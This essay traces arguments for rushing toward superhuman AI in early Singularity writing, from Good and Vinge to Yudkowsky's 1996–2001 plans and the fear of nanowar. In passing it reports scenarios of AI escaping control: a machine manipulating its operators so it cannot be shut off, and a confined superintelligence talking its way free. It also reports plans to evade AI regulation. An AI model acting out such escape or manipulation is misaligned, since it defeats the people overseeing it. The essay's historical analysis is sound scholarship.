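# Time-pressure arguments for rapid AI development in early Singularity thought

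## The Singularity and the first calls for haste

From the early 1960s, a few mathematicians, engineers and science-fiction writers expected people to build machines more intelligent than themselves within a few decades. They thought nobody could foresee what would happen after this event, which later became known as "the Singularity". Most of them asked whether and when it would happen, but some also argued that it should happen soon. Two reasons for haste recur in their writings up to the early 2000s. The first was that another technology might destroy humanity before the machines arrived. The second was that about 150,000 people died every day, and the sooner a superhuman intelligence arrived, the more of them it could save.

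### How an intelligence explosion would work

The mechanism behind most of these expectations came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about danger from AI, Muehlhauser (2012) traces it to a paper Good wrote in 1959. In it, Good wrote that once a machine is good enough at design, people can have it design a better machine, and an "explosion" follows. He thought the result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

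Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described the stages of development. He thought the main problem was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably reach the level of a human baby at many times the expense, and that of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then advance faster than ever before, with giant strides in medicine every month.

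Good's best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine would by definition be better at it than any engineer. Its successor would be a better designer still, and the improvement would continue with each new machine. Humans would have to build only the first one, which Good therefore called the last invention they need ever make.

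Good's argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that the distance from human intelligence to something far beyond it is short. B. V. Bowden, a computer pioneer, had objected that nobody needs a machine with human intelligence, since it is easier to make people in the usual way. Good granted that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but guessed it was "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy ultraintelligence. The second assumption is that machines can keep improving without reaching a ceiling. In the 1962 chapter, Good allowed that there might be one, in which case the machines would be merely "fantastically useful" for retrieving information and the explosion would have to wait for specially bred human geniuses. He thought it more likely than not that no ceiling existed. An editor's note at the end of the chapter added that some scientific problems might be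 so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them.

### Good on survival

Good began the 1965 paper: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He named no danger in that sentence and gave no date. In the next sentence he turned to the machine's design, which he thought required a better understanding of the human brain. Most of the paper is about meaning, memory and assemblies of nerve cells, and only about four of its roughly fifty pages cover ultraintelligent machines and their value.

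Good comes closest to giving a reason for haste in a remark quoted in Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. He said the machines would create social problems but might also solve them, along with the problems "created by microbes and men", and added that all this seemed to him "very real and urgent". Disease and human folly are good reasons to want such a machine. To conclude that it is needed early, a reader must also assume that a disaster will arrive within a certain time and that only an ultraintelligent machine can deal with it.

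Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who interviewed Good's friends after his death, takes the danger to be the nuclear arms race, pollution and war. This is Barrat's inference, though a reasonable one. He says Good formed the idea against the background of the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy's assassination and the fighting in Southeast Asia. The dates fit only in part. According to a note by Good, which flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* reproduces, the paper grew out of talks in October 1962, the month of the missile crisis, and January 1963. He finished a first draft in April 1963, seven months before Kennedy died. Good's own writing provides better evidence. In the 1962 chapter he imagined an American and a Russian machine meeting at a summit conference and deciding to merge. He wanted there eventually to be a single machine under United Nations control, which he called a possible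 route to world government. In a biographical note of 1998, where he took back the claim about survival, he described the opening sentence as his words "during the Cold War". So the Cold War was very probably the danger he had in mind, but he left unexplained how a machine would have defused it and why it had to do so by any particular year.

Good attached a condition to the promise of a last invention: the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out that people who quote the passage often omit it. The condition allows builders to switch the machine on before they know how to control it, since the machine is supposed to explain that afterwards. This makes haste look easier to justify, because nobody has to wait for a solution to the problem of control. But the machine's advice is worth having only if it is already well disposed toward the people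 asking for it, in which case the hard part of the problem has already been solved.

In a 1970 paper that Muehlhauser quotes, Good explained why people could not rely on cutting off the machine's power. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, later replace them with robots, and have its opponents ridiculed. People would have to watch its "motivation", as they do with politicians. Good wanted the machine built early, but he also proposed an association to consider the whole matter and hoped that others would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

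The roboticist Hans Moravec said more about the dangers that machines were to save people from. In *Mind Children* (1988), in a passage that Muehlhauser also reproduces, Moravec conceded that intelligent machines threaten human existence and asked why anyone should rush toward them. He answered that we have very little choice. Sooner or later, he argued, a deadly virus will evolve, an asteroid will strike, the sun will expand or a black hole will swallow the galaxy, and a bigger and more competent culture has a better chance of noticing such threats and coping with them. Most of the threats in this argument from survival, however, are slow or rare. An expanding sun is a reason to have powerful machines at some point in the next billion years or so, but hardly a reason to prefer having them in 2010 rather than 2060. An argument for hurry needed a threat that was likely within a lifetime.

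### Drexler's nanotechnology

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler described the prospect of molecular nanotechnology, in which programmable machines would build objects atom by atom and some could also build copies of themselves. Two fears that recur in the later debate come from this book.

The better known is "grey goo". *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey, credits Drexler with the first warning that tiny self-copying machines able to live in the open could turn the natural world into more of themselves. In his example, artificial "plants" with "leaves" no more efficient than the solar cells of the 1980s could out-compete real plants and crowd the biosphere with foliage that nothing can eat. The survey records that writers had worried about self-reproducing machines since the 1910s. Drexler tied the worry to research he expected engineers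 to pursue, and he was the first to discuss safeguards for molecular-scale machines.

The other fear is war. In *Policy and Prospects*, the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded to prepare for nanotechnology, describes how one might begin. Japan leads in molecular manufacturing, Europe follows with some hostility, and the United States joins late with large resources. The military uses are obvious to everyone, secret programmes start alongside the public ones, and the strategists who play through the possibilities "come away shaken". In this scenario, each power's fear of coming second is enough to create the danger of war, even if none of them is reckless.

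Drexler's remedy, which did not depend on an ultraintelligent machine, was partly regulatory. Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* credits his book with the idea of separating experimental devices from approved products. Approved products could become cheap and plentiful, so ordinary customers would have no motive to break the safety rules. The larger part was a strategy in which a responsible group, which Drexler hoped would be an alliance of democracies, would reach the technology first and use its lead to build defences before anyone else could attack. He imagined automatic systems that would hunt down dangerous replicators, somewhat as white blood cells fight an infection.

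This too is a call for speed, since a responsible group that arrives second is of little use. But Drexler wanted that group to win the race for nanotechnology. Anyone who uses the danger he described to argue for early AI must also claim that the defences would fail or come too late, and that a superhuman intelligence could be ready sooner and would do better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on AI, made these claims in the plans he published from 1996 on.

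### Vinge's forecast

The word "Singularity" reached most of these people through Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, an essay for a March 1993 symposium co-sponsored by NASA, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. An acquaintance had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things "in thirty years" for thirty years. Vinge therefore gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

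Vinge's Singularity is broader than Good's intelligence explosion. He listed four ways to reach it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend on better hardware, and he based his dates largely on its steady progress. All four involve the runaway process Good described, in which greater intelligence speeds up the making of still greater intelligence. Later writers often stopped distinguishing this mechanism from the event. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, for example, treat "intelligence explosion" and "Singularity" as two names for one thing in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

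Vinge admitted that the Singularity might never happen. At a 1992 workshop, most participants estimated that computers were ten to forty years from matching the raw power of the human brain. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the computers of the day could fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. If the minority was right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would start to level off in the early 2000s and there would be no runaway.

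Vinge did not think anyone could prevent the Singularity, if it was possible at all, because of competition. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against it only ensures that somebody else gets there first. He applied the same reasoning to safety measures. Rules strict enough to hold a superhuman mind would leave it less able than an unrestricted one, which human rivals would then prefer. Drexler had argued that people could confine such machines and examine their results safely. Vinge disagreed, asking his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the captives would surely hit on "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. According to Muehlhauser, a writer named Cade had made an earlier argument from competition in 1966, claiming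 that a nation led by a superior machine would rise to dominate the world and that some country was therefore bound to build one.

Vinge did not argue in any of this that the Singularity should come quickly. He thought the time after it could be "pretty bad", with the physical extinction of humanity as one possibility and perhaps not the most frightening. He complained that Good had stopped short of the most disturbing consequence, which is that such a machine would not be anyone's tool. He admitted that he would sometimes be more comfortable if these events were a thousand years away instead of twenty. Good saw the machine as a rescue that should not be delayed, while Vinge saw it as a threat that could not be delayed.

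Vinge's recommendations concern the route to the Singularity more than the speed. He compared it to an avalanche that people start, and wrote that they therefore have some freedom to set the initial conditions. He suggested more work on amplifying human intelligence with computers, including projects meant to bring the Singularity closer along that path, because he had hoped it would be safer than pure AI. By the end of the essay he was no longer sure that it would. Still, a reader who accepts his view of competition can easily conclude, as Vinge did not, that if somebody is going to bring about the Singularity whatever the law says, people who trust their own intentions have a reason to do it first.

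### The mailing lists and the institute

Readers who drew such conclusions found each other online. The Extropians were a loose movement of technological optimists who favoured longer lives and the use of technology to improve human beings. Their mailing list began in 1991, and Muehlhauser says it hosted hundreds of discussions whose ideas Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others later developed in public. Subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, so much of the early argument is unavailable.

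The surviving posts often read like engineers comparing estimates. In late 1998 Yudkowsky told the list that he could build a transhuman intelligence for the same price as a project then under discussion. Eugene Leitl, another member, asked how he would do it for about a billion dollars and on what schedule. Yudkowsky replied that he had heard no schedules from "the self-replicator people" either, and that his figure was purely intuitive. He later started a more specialised list, SL4, named after "shock level four", the top of a scale he had devised for how startling an idea about the future is. In 2000 he and two supporters founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to build the kind of AI they had been discussing.

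### Two separate reasons for haste

Two arguments for speed often appeared side by side on these lists, and they are easy to confuse because they support the same conclusion. According to the *deadline argument*, AI must arrive before some other development ruins the chance of a good outcome. This assumes that AI would remove the other danger without introducing an equal one. The harm from delay depends on the size of that other danger, and if there is none, the argument gives no reason to hurry. Suppose, for illustration, that nanotechnology had a one per cent chance of destroying humanity in each year without a superintelligence to prevent it. Waiting ten years would then carry an extinction risk of a little under ten per cent.

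The *mortality argument* is that delay should be counted in lives, because a successful Singularity would have saved the people who die each day before it arrives. At 150,000 deaths a day, a year's delay comes to about 55 million lives. The argument does not require a rival danger, such as a destructive replicator, and would apply even in an otherwise safe world where people still aged and fell ill. It assumes, however, that superhuman intelligence would end most death soon after it arrived. In 1962, Good expected the machines to eliminate disease, and worried about overpopulation as a result. Vinge thought immortality achievable if everything went as well as anyone could hope. Neither of them calculated how many lives would be lost by waiting.

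The two arguments also fail under different conditions. If Drexler's defences worked, the deadline would disappear, but people would still die at the same rate. A cure for ageing developed without AI would remove most of the mortality argument but would not reduce the danger from nanotechnology.

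## Plans to build AI before nanotechnology, 1996 to 2001

Yudkowsky later based his plans on the deadline argument, but his first call for speed mentioned no deadline. In *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996), a message to the Extropian list, he announced two web pages, one of which gave an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. He had found the idea of the Singularity a few months earlier in a book by Vinge. He recalled in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998) that when he read it, he knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

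The meaning was "interim" because Yudkowsky thought people do not know what, if anything, is ultimately worth doing. A greater mind might find out, so until then the best thing to do was to create one. This is a reason to build such a mind at some point, but a weak reason to hurry, since the answer would presumably be the same a thousand years later. By March 1999 he agreed, writing to the list that his rush had nothing to do with the meaning of life and that, from an altruistic point of view, he did not care whether the Singularity came now or in ten thousand years. He was in a hurry because humanity became more likely to wipe itself out the longer it waited. That risk was his only argument for speed in this post, since he would have objected to a wait of ten thousand years if he had been counting daily deaths.

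In *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, den Otter (1999), another member of the list, quoted and disputed the post's estimates. Yudkowsky gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". His most realistic date for a seed AI that would surpass human intelligence was 2020, but he expected nanowar before 2015. His most optimistic date for Elisson, the seed AI he hoped to build himself, was 2006, and his earliest date for nanowar was 2003. War came first in both comparisons, by at least five years in the first and three in the second. On these dates, AI would come first only if its builders did unusually well and nanotechnology was slow to arrive. He did not explain how he got 30% from these dates, but a low figure is consistent with them.

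### Why he expected nanotechnology to end in war

Drexler had hoped that a responsible group would reach nanotechnology first and build defences before anyone attacked. Yudkowsky had been arguing since 1997 that this would fail. In *Re: Goo prophylaxis*, from August of that year, he compared nanotechnological weapons with nuclear ones. Nanotechnology, he wrote, could completely subdue an enemy within days, and everyone could have it because it reproduces. He thought that three or four powers with nanotechnology would be about as stable as the nuclear standoff, apart from the chance that a first strike would succeed, but that more than a hundred would be like the same number of nuclear arsenals, each with a different owner, and humanity would be doomed.

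The next month Yudkowsky argued that Drexler's remedy, an "immune system" of protective nanomachines, was likely to cause war. He expected governments to fall back on mutual assured destruction, in which nobody attacks because the victim can still destroy the attacker. An immune system would upset that balance, as anti-missile systems do, because a state that is safe from retaliation is free to attack. Its rivals would therefore have a reason to strike before the system was ready.

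Yudkowsky also thought nanotechnology favoured the attacker more than nuclear weapons did. In *RE: Nanotech Arms Race* (1999), Billy Brown, a fellow subscriber, quoted his suggestion that nanomachines could build fusion bombs without a large supply of uranium, so any shield against hostile machines would also have to withstand nuclear explosions. Brown agreed about the destructive potential but was less willing to accept that the people developing nanotechnology would be careless. In *Re: Major Technologies* (1999), Yudkowsky quoted his own prediction that researchers at Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, or at the Foresight Institute would naively release their results and somebody would reduce the Earth to grey goo. Brown had answered that the people at Foresight took the danger seriously and had thought hard about how to avoid it.

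An August 1999 post in the thread *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading* gave a more detailed account of what would happen if Zyvex succeeded. Either the American government would confiscate the technology, or the company would have to hide it until it could fight the government and win, which the poster thought unlikely. Once the government had the technology, it would conquer the world or keep the secret, or the secret would leak and somebody would launch a nuclear strike to prevent the worst. The poster was unsure how events would go, but expected them to end in dictatorship or nanowar.

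When Yudkowsky set out his argument at length in 2000, he also cited in support a paper on nanotechnology and international security, apparently the one by Mark Gubrud in the Foresight Institute's archives. Gubrud argued that highly automated military production would make a confrontation between roughly equal powers unstable. Each side would feel pressure to start rearming first, and once large forces stood close together at sea and in space, the first to strike would have an advantage. Older weapons, including nuclear ones, would become vulnerable to new kinds of attack.

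These are good reasons to expect an arms race and perhaps a war, but they don't establish that the war would kill everyone or that it would follow soon after the invention. Yudkowsky acknowledged this gap in 2000, writing that he found the descent into chaos hard to picture and had found no account of the stages nanotechnology would pass through, what it could do at each stage, or how long the software would take. The length of the deadline depends on these details. If twenty years separated the first crude assembler from a weapon that could destroy humanity, developers would have twenty more years to build AI.

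### The Plan to Singularity

On New Year's Day 2000, Yudkowsky told the list that his plan was open to the public and that the target date was 2010 if work began soon (*SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, 2000). He meant the document as a programme for changing the future and intended to spend his life carrying it out. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defined success as the existence of at least one mind beyond the human level with enough power to prevent catastrophe, and failure as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the Solar System. It counted a war that killed billions as at least a partial failure.

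Yudkowsky justifies the date by arguing that once nanotechnology exists, several organisations will develop nanoweapons as fast as they can and use them for blackmail or attack, while individuals try to seize control from inside and outside. He thinks most people on Earth will probably be casualties, with a significant chance that nobody survives. Nuclear weapons did not lead to this, he argues, because they have built-in limitations that make war unlikely, and nanoweapons lack them. He concludes that life as we know it will end "either when we blow ourselves up or invent better minds". Since people cannot choose to keep things as they are, he argues, they should try to make sure that the better minds come first.

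Yudkowsky asked for a seed AI by 2010 and preferably by 2005. He called 2010 a "probable deadline" rather than the most likely date for AI. He thought it equally possible that AI and nanotechnology would both develop more slowly, and said he would be overjoyed to have until 2020, but he thought nobody could count on that. This makes the plan easier to defend than a forecast would have been, because it is reasonable to prepare for an early danger without believing that an early date is the most likely. It also means that the plan's drawbacks have to be acceptable even if the danger comes late.

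Yudkowsky thought that to finish in time, AI would have to grow as fast as the early Web, and that this required a whole industry. Volunteers would first write Flare, a new programming language, and Aicore, an open framework for AI, as volunteers had written Linux. Businesses would use these tools to find bugs, translate old programs and make software more cheaply. The savings would attract companies, which would bring programmers, money and computing power. After some years the AI would understand programs well enough to rewrite its own code. A dedicated team would build Elisson only after that, and would run it on rented supercomputers. He estimated that about $100,000 would start the work and $300,000 would keep it going for three years, though he expected to need far more later.

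Many researchers had promised human-level AI before and failed. Yudkowsky thought their failures were mostly irrelevant, because only one program, Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, had been a real attempt at a mind. Eurisko had done well at games and circuit design. Yudkowsky found it comforting that there was no long history of failure. The same fact could as easily have worried him, since one program that stopped far short of human intelligence is little evidence of how long the remaining work will take.

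Meeting the deadline also required AI to become powerful soon after it reached the human level. Max More, a leading Extropian, had objected that human-level AI was likely but doubted that it would immediately jump beyond that level. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) answered with a version of Good's intelligence explosion in which a seed AI keeps making its own code more efficient. The AI gets stuck if the gains in intelligence shrink at each step, but it keeps improving if each gain produces another at least as large. He called the level at which this continuing improvement begins the "Transcend Point". He guessed that an AI would be stuck below human intelligence until it understood its own architecture, and would then quickly pass the human level.

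Yudkowsky conceded that More could be right. With exactly the wrong combination of computing power and efficiency, an AI might stay at about the human level for years, until hardware improved, though he thought ten years was the upper limit. That delay would be harmless if there were no rush, but with nanotechnology expected around 2010, a seed AI that reached human level in 2010 and stayed there until 2020 would come too late.

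### Current Rate No Singularity

To compare the technologies, Yudkowsky used a measure he called Current Rate No Singularity, or CRNS. A technology's CRNS date is the year it would arrive if work on it continued at its current pace, nobody made a special effort, and none of the other technologies on the list came first. He estimated the date for AI, for instance, as if engineers did not yet have nanocomputers, and the date for uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) as if they did not have nanotechnology. The dates therefore leave out how the early arrival of one technology would speed up the others.

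A July 1999 exchange in *Re: IA vs. AI was: longevity vs singularity* contains an earlier set of the dates given in the Plan.

| Technology | July 1999 | *The Plan to Singularity* |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | 2015 | 2012, then 2010 or earlier |
| AI | 2020 | 2020 |
| Uploading | 2040 | 2040 |
| Uploading for most people | 2060 | 2060 |

Yudkowsky started from Drexler's prediction, quoted in *Wired* in 1995, that nanotechnology would arrive in 2015. After adjusting for later developments, he gave it a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, a 65% chance of arriving between 2007 and 2015, and an even chance of arriving by 2012. If the remaining probability is split equally between earlier and later years, the chance of nanotechnology arriving was between 3% and 18% before 2005, and between 18% and 50% before 2010. This explains why he preferred the earlier target. He then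 moved the even-odds date to 2010 or sooner because of reported breakthroughs and large new investments. By that estimate, an AI finished in 2010 had at best about an even chance of arriving before nanotechnology.

The other dates are less well supported. Yudkowsky called them "best guesses" and put off explaining how he derived them, but they determine which technologies could arrive in time. By his estimates, AI in 2000 was twenty years away at the current rate of progress. Building it by 2010 would require doubling that rate, and building it by 2005 would require quadrupling it. Uploading was forty years away, so even the 2010 target would require at least four times the current rate. Uploading was also harder to speed up because it required new ways of examining the brain, whereas anyone with a computer could contribute to a programming project, and money could buy more programmers. He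 concluded that uploading had basically no chance of beating nanotechnology.

In the 1999 exchange, the poster made the same point against den Otter, who wanted to wait for uploading and then upload everyone on the project at once. The poster argued that if nanotechnology came in 2015 and most people could not upload until 2060, somebody would have to prevent nanowar for 45 years. The poster doubted that this was possible and wanted den Otter to stop all war and eliminate drug use first as proof.

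### The plan's own arithmetic

Yudkowsky called the art of choosing between futures "navigation". The method is to list the possible futures, estimate how likely each action makes them, multiply each probability by the value of that future, and choose the action with the highest total. The choice depends on how much each action shifts the probabilities, so even a very likely future is irrelevant if nothing anyone does will affect it.

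He gave an example without working it out. Action 1 leads to nanowar with a probability of 30% and to the Singularity with a probability of 50%. Action 2 leads to nanowar with a probability of 20% and to the Singularity with a probability of 45%. Let the Singularity be worth *S*, let nanowar cost *W*, and count every other outcome as zero:

- Action 1 is worth 0.50*S* − 0.30*W*.
- Action 2 is worth 0.45*S* − 0.20*W*.

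Action 2 lowers the probability of the Singularity by five percentage points and the probability of nanowar by ten. It is the better choice if 0.10*W* is greater than 0.05*S*, that is, if nanowar is more than half as bad as the Singularity is good. If *S* is 100 and *W* is 60, action 1 scores 32 and action 2 scores 33. If *W* is 40, the scores are 38 and 37, so action 1 is better.

The result depends heavily on assigning zero value to all other outcomes. Those outcomes have a probability of 20% under action 1 and 35% under action 2, and they include every world in which people simply carry on. If extinction still counts as zero but the worlds that carry on have a value of *X*, action 2 is better when *X* is more than a third of *S*. Yudkowsky did not believe such worlds could carry on for long, so for him their value lay mostly in the chance of a later Singularity. At the 30% chance he had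 given humanity in 1999, *X* would be 0.3*S*, and action 1 would be slightly better.

This result is too close to rely on by Yudkowsky's own rule, which was that navigation is the wrong tool when small changes in the assumptions change the advice. He wrote that he had never used the arithmetic himself, since getting the quantities right to within a factor of ten was usually enough. Action 2 in the example could easily be a policy of slowing nanotechnology down, even if that set AI back somewhat, and the method does not favour haste over such a policy. Yudkowsky favoured haste because he believed that no such policy would work, and he had a maxim that trying to suppress a technology only does more damage. In a message of March 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) wished a correspondent luck in preventing nanowar but called the task hopeless in the long run.

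### What the deadline justified

Almost any Singularity looks acceptable if the alternative is extinction. Yudkowsky wrote, "I don't think we can afford to be picky, at all," about which kind it was. Some of his readers would have preferred minds that began as human beings to minds that began as programs, because they thought the former might be nicer. He told them that even if they were right, they should not sabotage AI projects, because sabotage would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and nanowar more likely. The argument is sound as long as the difference between the two kinds is small compared with the difference between either of them and extinction. A reader who thought that AI was likely to kill everyone would have no reason to accept it.

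One such reader, den Otter, held that any superintelligence other than oneself was an unacceptable threat, and that a rational person should delay the Singularity, almost regardless of the consequences, until he could become a superintelligence himself. Yudkowsky (1999) replied the same day, under the same heading, that if everyone reasoned like this they would all sabotage one another in "a snake-pit", where six billion people competing for one place would each start with a one-in-six-billion chance. In July, when den Otter called the AI route reckless to the point of suicide, Yudkowsky (1999) answered in *Re: IA vs. AI was: longevity vs singularity* that he had used almost the same words about trying to slow the Singularity down.

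The deadline also shaped Yudkowsky's plans for dealing with regulation. He did not expect the United States to ban AI research outright, but he wanted his supporters to oppose regulation and to evade it if it passed. He wanted them to keep copies of their work in several other countries and be prepared to move the project to Australia or, if necessary, China. If a complete ban came, he thought the programmers might have to work in secret, exchanging encrypted code under hidden identities. He had also dropped an earlier idea of running the final program across the Internet, mainly because it would have given regulators and protesters an obvious target.

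Yudkowsky hoped to attract little attention in the meantime. He thought the work would be easiest if rich supporters in Silicon Valley paid for it, politicians did not interfere, and the owners of supercomputers either believed in the project or chose to ignore it when the time came. He doubted that this was possible, since somebody would spread the idea anyway, and he expected a bad reaction when it spread. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a companion text, predicted that the world would be "a madhouse" if the last stage happened in public and took longer than milliseconds.

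The people who were to do the work had their own mailing list, founded in March 1999. Its announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), described the members as wanting the Singularity "as fast as possible". It restricted discussion to specific efforts and immediate choices, and left debate about the Singularity itself to other places. The rule was sensible for a group with a job to finish, but it also meant that the members most committed to the deadline had agreed not to discuss on the list whether the deadline was real.

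Yudkowsky worried that an AI industry growing fast enough to meet the target could put enormous stress on the economy and cause mass unemployment. He therefore wanted to bring forward uses that would help people adapt, such as AI for education, and to avoid speeding up those that would replace workers before new jobs appeared. He also wrote that AI in every computer could be "nearly as bad as nanotechnology", though he declined to say in public how. He nevertheless refused to apply this selective approach to the Singularity itself.

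### If nanotechnology came first

Nanotechnology was increasingly in the news, and Yudkowsky feared that Drexler's field had too much of a head start, so he included fallbacks in his plan. By this time he thought war was far more likely and far more deadly than grey goo, but the same precautions would protect against both.

One of Yudkowsky's proposals was to build survival stations, most likely in space. Each would support life indefinitely and hold enough people to grow into a reasonably large society. The stations would have to exist before military nanotechnology did and be out of the line of fire. He placed the survival of the species above that of individuals, including himself, because he thought somebody would eventually write an AI if any intelligent life remained in the Solar System. Engineers could do most of the design in advance, so that the stations could launch soon after nanotechnology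 was invented. As a first step, he suggested paying for a paper on what a station would require.

Yudkowsky expected more from a seed AI designed in advance for computers that did not yet exist. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, made up for its lack of insight by examining vast numbers of moves. Similarly, he thought, a crude seed AI might make up for poor design by running on a computer built with nanotechnology. If the program was ready beforehand, the dangerous period would last only from the invention of nanotechnology to the first nanocomputers. He called this the single most effective strategy if nanotechnology came first.

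In the March 2000 message, Yudkowsky asked his correspondent to get nanocomputers developed as fast as possible, and to hold off nanowar for at least a couple of years after they were invented. He said he needed at least 10¹⁷ operations per second and 10¹⁴ bytes of memory. To succeed by brute force, he would probably need 10²¹ operations per second and 10¹⁶ bytes, which he described as a hundred times human capacity running at a hundred times human speed.

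This fallback fits awkwardly with the rest of the argument, which holds that AI must be built before nanotechnology. Here one branch of nanotechnology makes AI possible, and Yudkowsky wanted to speed it up. Whether that would help depends on whether nanocomputers arrive before nanoweapons and whether a couple of years of peace is realistic. He said little about how to secure that peace, and his own account of the arms race suggests that it would be difficult.

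The remaining fallbacks were more desperate. One was to attach nanodevices to a volunteer's neurons, in the hope of making that person clever enough to finish the AI. But Yudkowsky noted that machines able to work safely inside a living brain are much harder to make than weapons and would probably come later. He also considered that the prospect of nanotechnology alone might start a nuclear war. He thought humanity would probably survive one, perhaps in Australia, and would face the same race again after ten or fifty years. He therefore proposed storing knowledge about AI and computer hardware where it would outlast the war, so that AI would have a better start the next time.

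### The premise that a greater mind would be ethical

In the plan's arithmetic, "Singularity" is a single outcome with a single value, so the calculation omits transition risk, the danger that the new mind itself destroys humanity. Yudkowsky had considered this danger and left it out for reasons he had worked out over several years.

Yudkowsky recalled that when he wrote his first pages in 1996, he was sure that "the Powers will be ethical" and that he would therefore survive and become one of them. "Powers" was a word from Vinge's fiction for minds far beyond the human. By September 1998 he still thought they would be ethical, but he was no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart for their atoms, because an ethical mind might find a better use for the material.

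Yudkowsky wrote that his dedication was more or less the same whether the probability of the darker outcomes was 0% or 90%. He reasoned that if the Powers were ethical and still replaced humanity, they would be right to do so, and humanity would have died "giving birth to something greater". If life turned out to have no meaning, no outcome was better than any other, so he said in *Singularity Analysis* that this case "cancels out" of any calculation about where to put one's effort. The choice therefore mattered only in the remaining case, where a greater mind does what is good.

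The reasoning depends on the claim that sufficient intelligence leads to the right goals. On the day of his dispute with den Otter, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in another message that with enough superintelligence he and a fellow list member would have arrived at the same truth "no matter what ideas we started out with". If so, neither the builders' own values nor the care they take over the machine's values makes a lasting difference. By November 1999, in *Re: Posthumans in Nature*, he was calling humanity's fate under the Powers a "hidden variable", unknown to people but the same whether the first Power began as a program, an enhanced human or a combination of the two.

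A hidden variable of this kind does not change how plans compare. If there is a 60% chance that a superintelligence will treat people well, and nothing anyone does can change it, then it reduces every plan's chance of success by the same proportion, and the plan most likely to reach the Singularity is still the best. Yudkowsky could therefore tell den Otter that he should want an AI Power as fast as possible "almost regardless" of the odds that it would be hostile. He could hold this view without believing that AI was safe, as long as he believed that waiting could not make it safer and that everyone would die without it.

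The conclusion can change if care affects how likely a Singularity is to go well. Suppose a fast plan has a 50% chance of reaching the Singularity and a slower one has a 45% chance. If 60% of Singularities go well under both, the fast plan offers a 30% chance of a good outcome and the slow one 27%. But if the extra time raises the share that go well from 60% to 80%, the slow plan offers 36%. The choice then depends on how much a year of work improves safety, which Yudkowsky's premise had made unnecessary to ask.

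The Plan included some precautions. Yudkowsky wanted later versions of Aicore to have a safe and fairly complete goal system, in case one of them began to improve itself earlier than expected. But he treated this as one feature among many, and did not suggest postponing the target date if it was not ready.

### The Institute and Friendly AI

According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky had marked large parts of the Plan as obsolete by 1 September 2000, five weeks after the Singularity Institute was founded. He had come to believe that a seed AI would need fewer resources than he had thought. He wrote in an added note that the AI industry might be unnecessary, that the Institute did not currently plan to develop its software in the open, and that a private team would build the seed AI in three stages. The old strategy remained as a fallback.

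The expected dates hardly changed. In October 2000 the Institute guessed, on its web page introducing the Singularity, that its AI would surpass human beings between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, depending heavily on funding. In January, Yudkowsky had believed that building AI by 2010 would take a worldwide industry. Nine months later, the plan was for a small team to do it alone. He may have found a shorter route, but the earlier target had come from the expected date of nanotechnology, not from any estimate of the work, and it is at least suspicious that a completely different estimate of the work produced nearly the same year.

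The premise about ethics changed more. The Institute's stated mission was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". On its October page, it also said that minds beyond the human level would be friendly to humanity "with respect to our proposed AI design", and that the Institute would not exist otherwise. In 1999, whether such minds would be friendly had been a hidden variable that was the same for every route. Now it depended on how the builders designed the machine, so another team's design might lead to a different answer.

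*Creating Friendly AI*, which the Institute published in 2001, described the design features that Yudkowsky thought would make an AI benevolent. It also discussed how an AI's psychology might differ from a human's, and how far the differences would depend on its designers' decisions. Benevolence was now something that engineers had to build and could fail to build. The argument for building AI quickly should therefore have accounted for transition risk and for the time the extra work would take.

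Yudkowsky nevertheless left the passages about beating nanotechnology by 2005 or 2010 unchanged when he last revised the Plan in April 2001, two months before *Creating Friendly AI* appeared. He was no more patient in May 2001, when he wrote in *Re: making microsingularities* of a "Friendly nanotech-equipped superintelligence" and expected the last tribes of hunter-gatherers to join the transhuman world on the same day he did. He also noted that a significant faction considered the idea of a slow Singularity silly.

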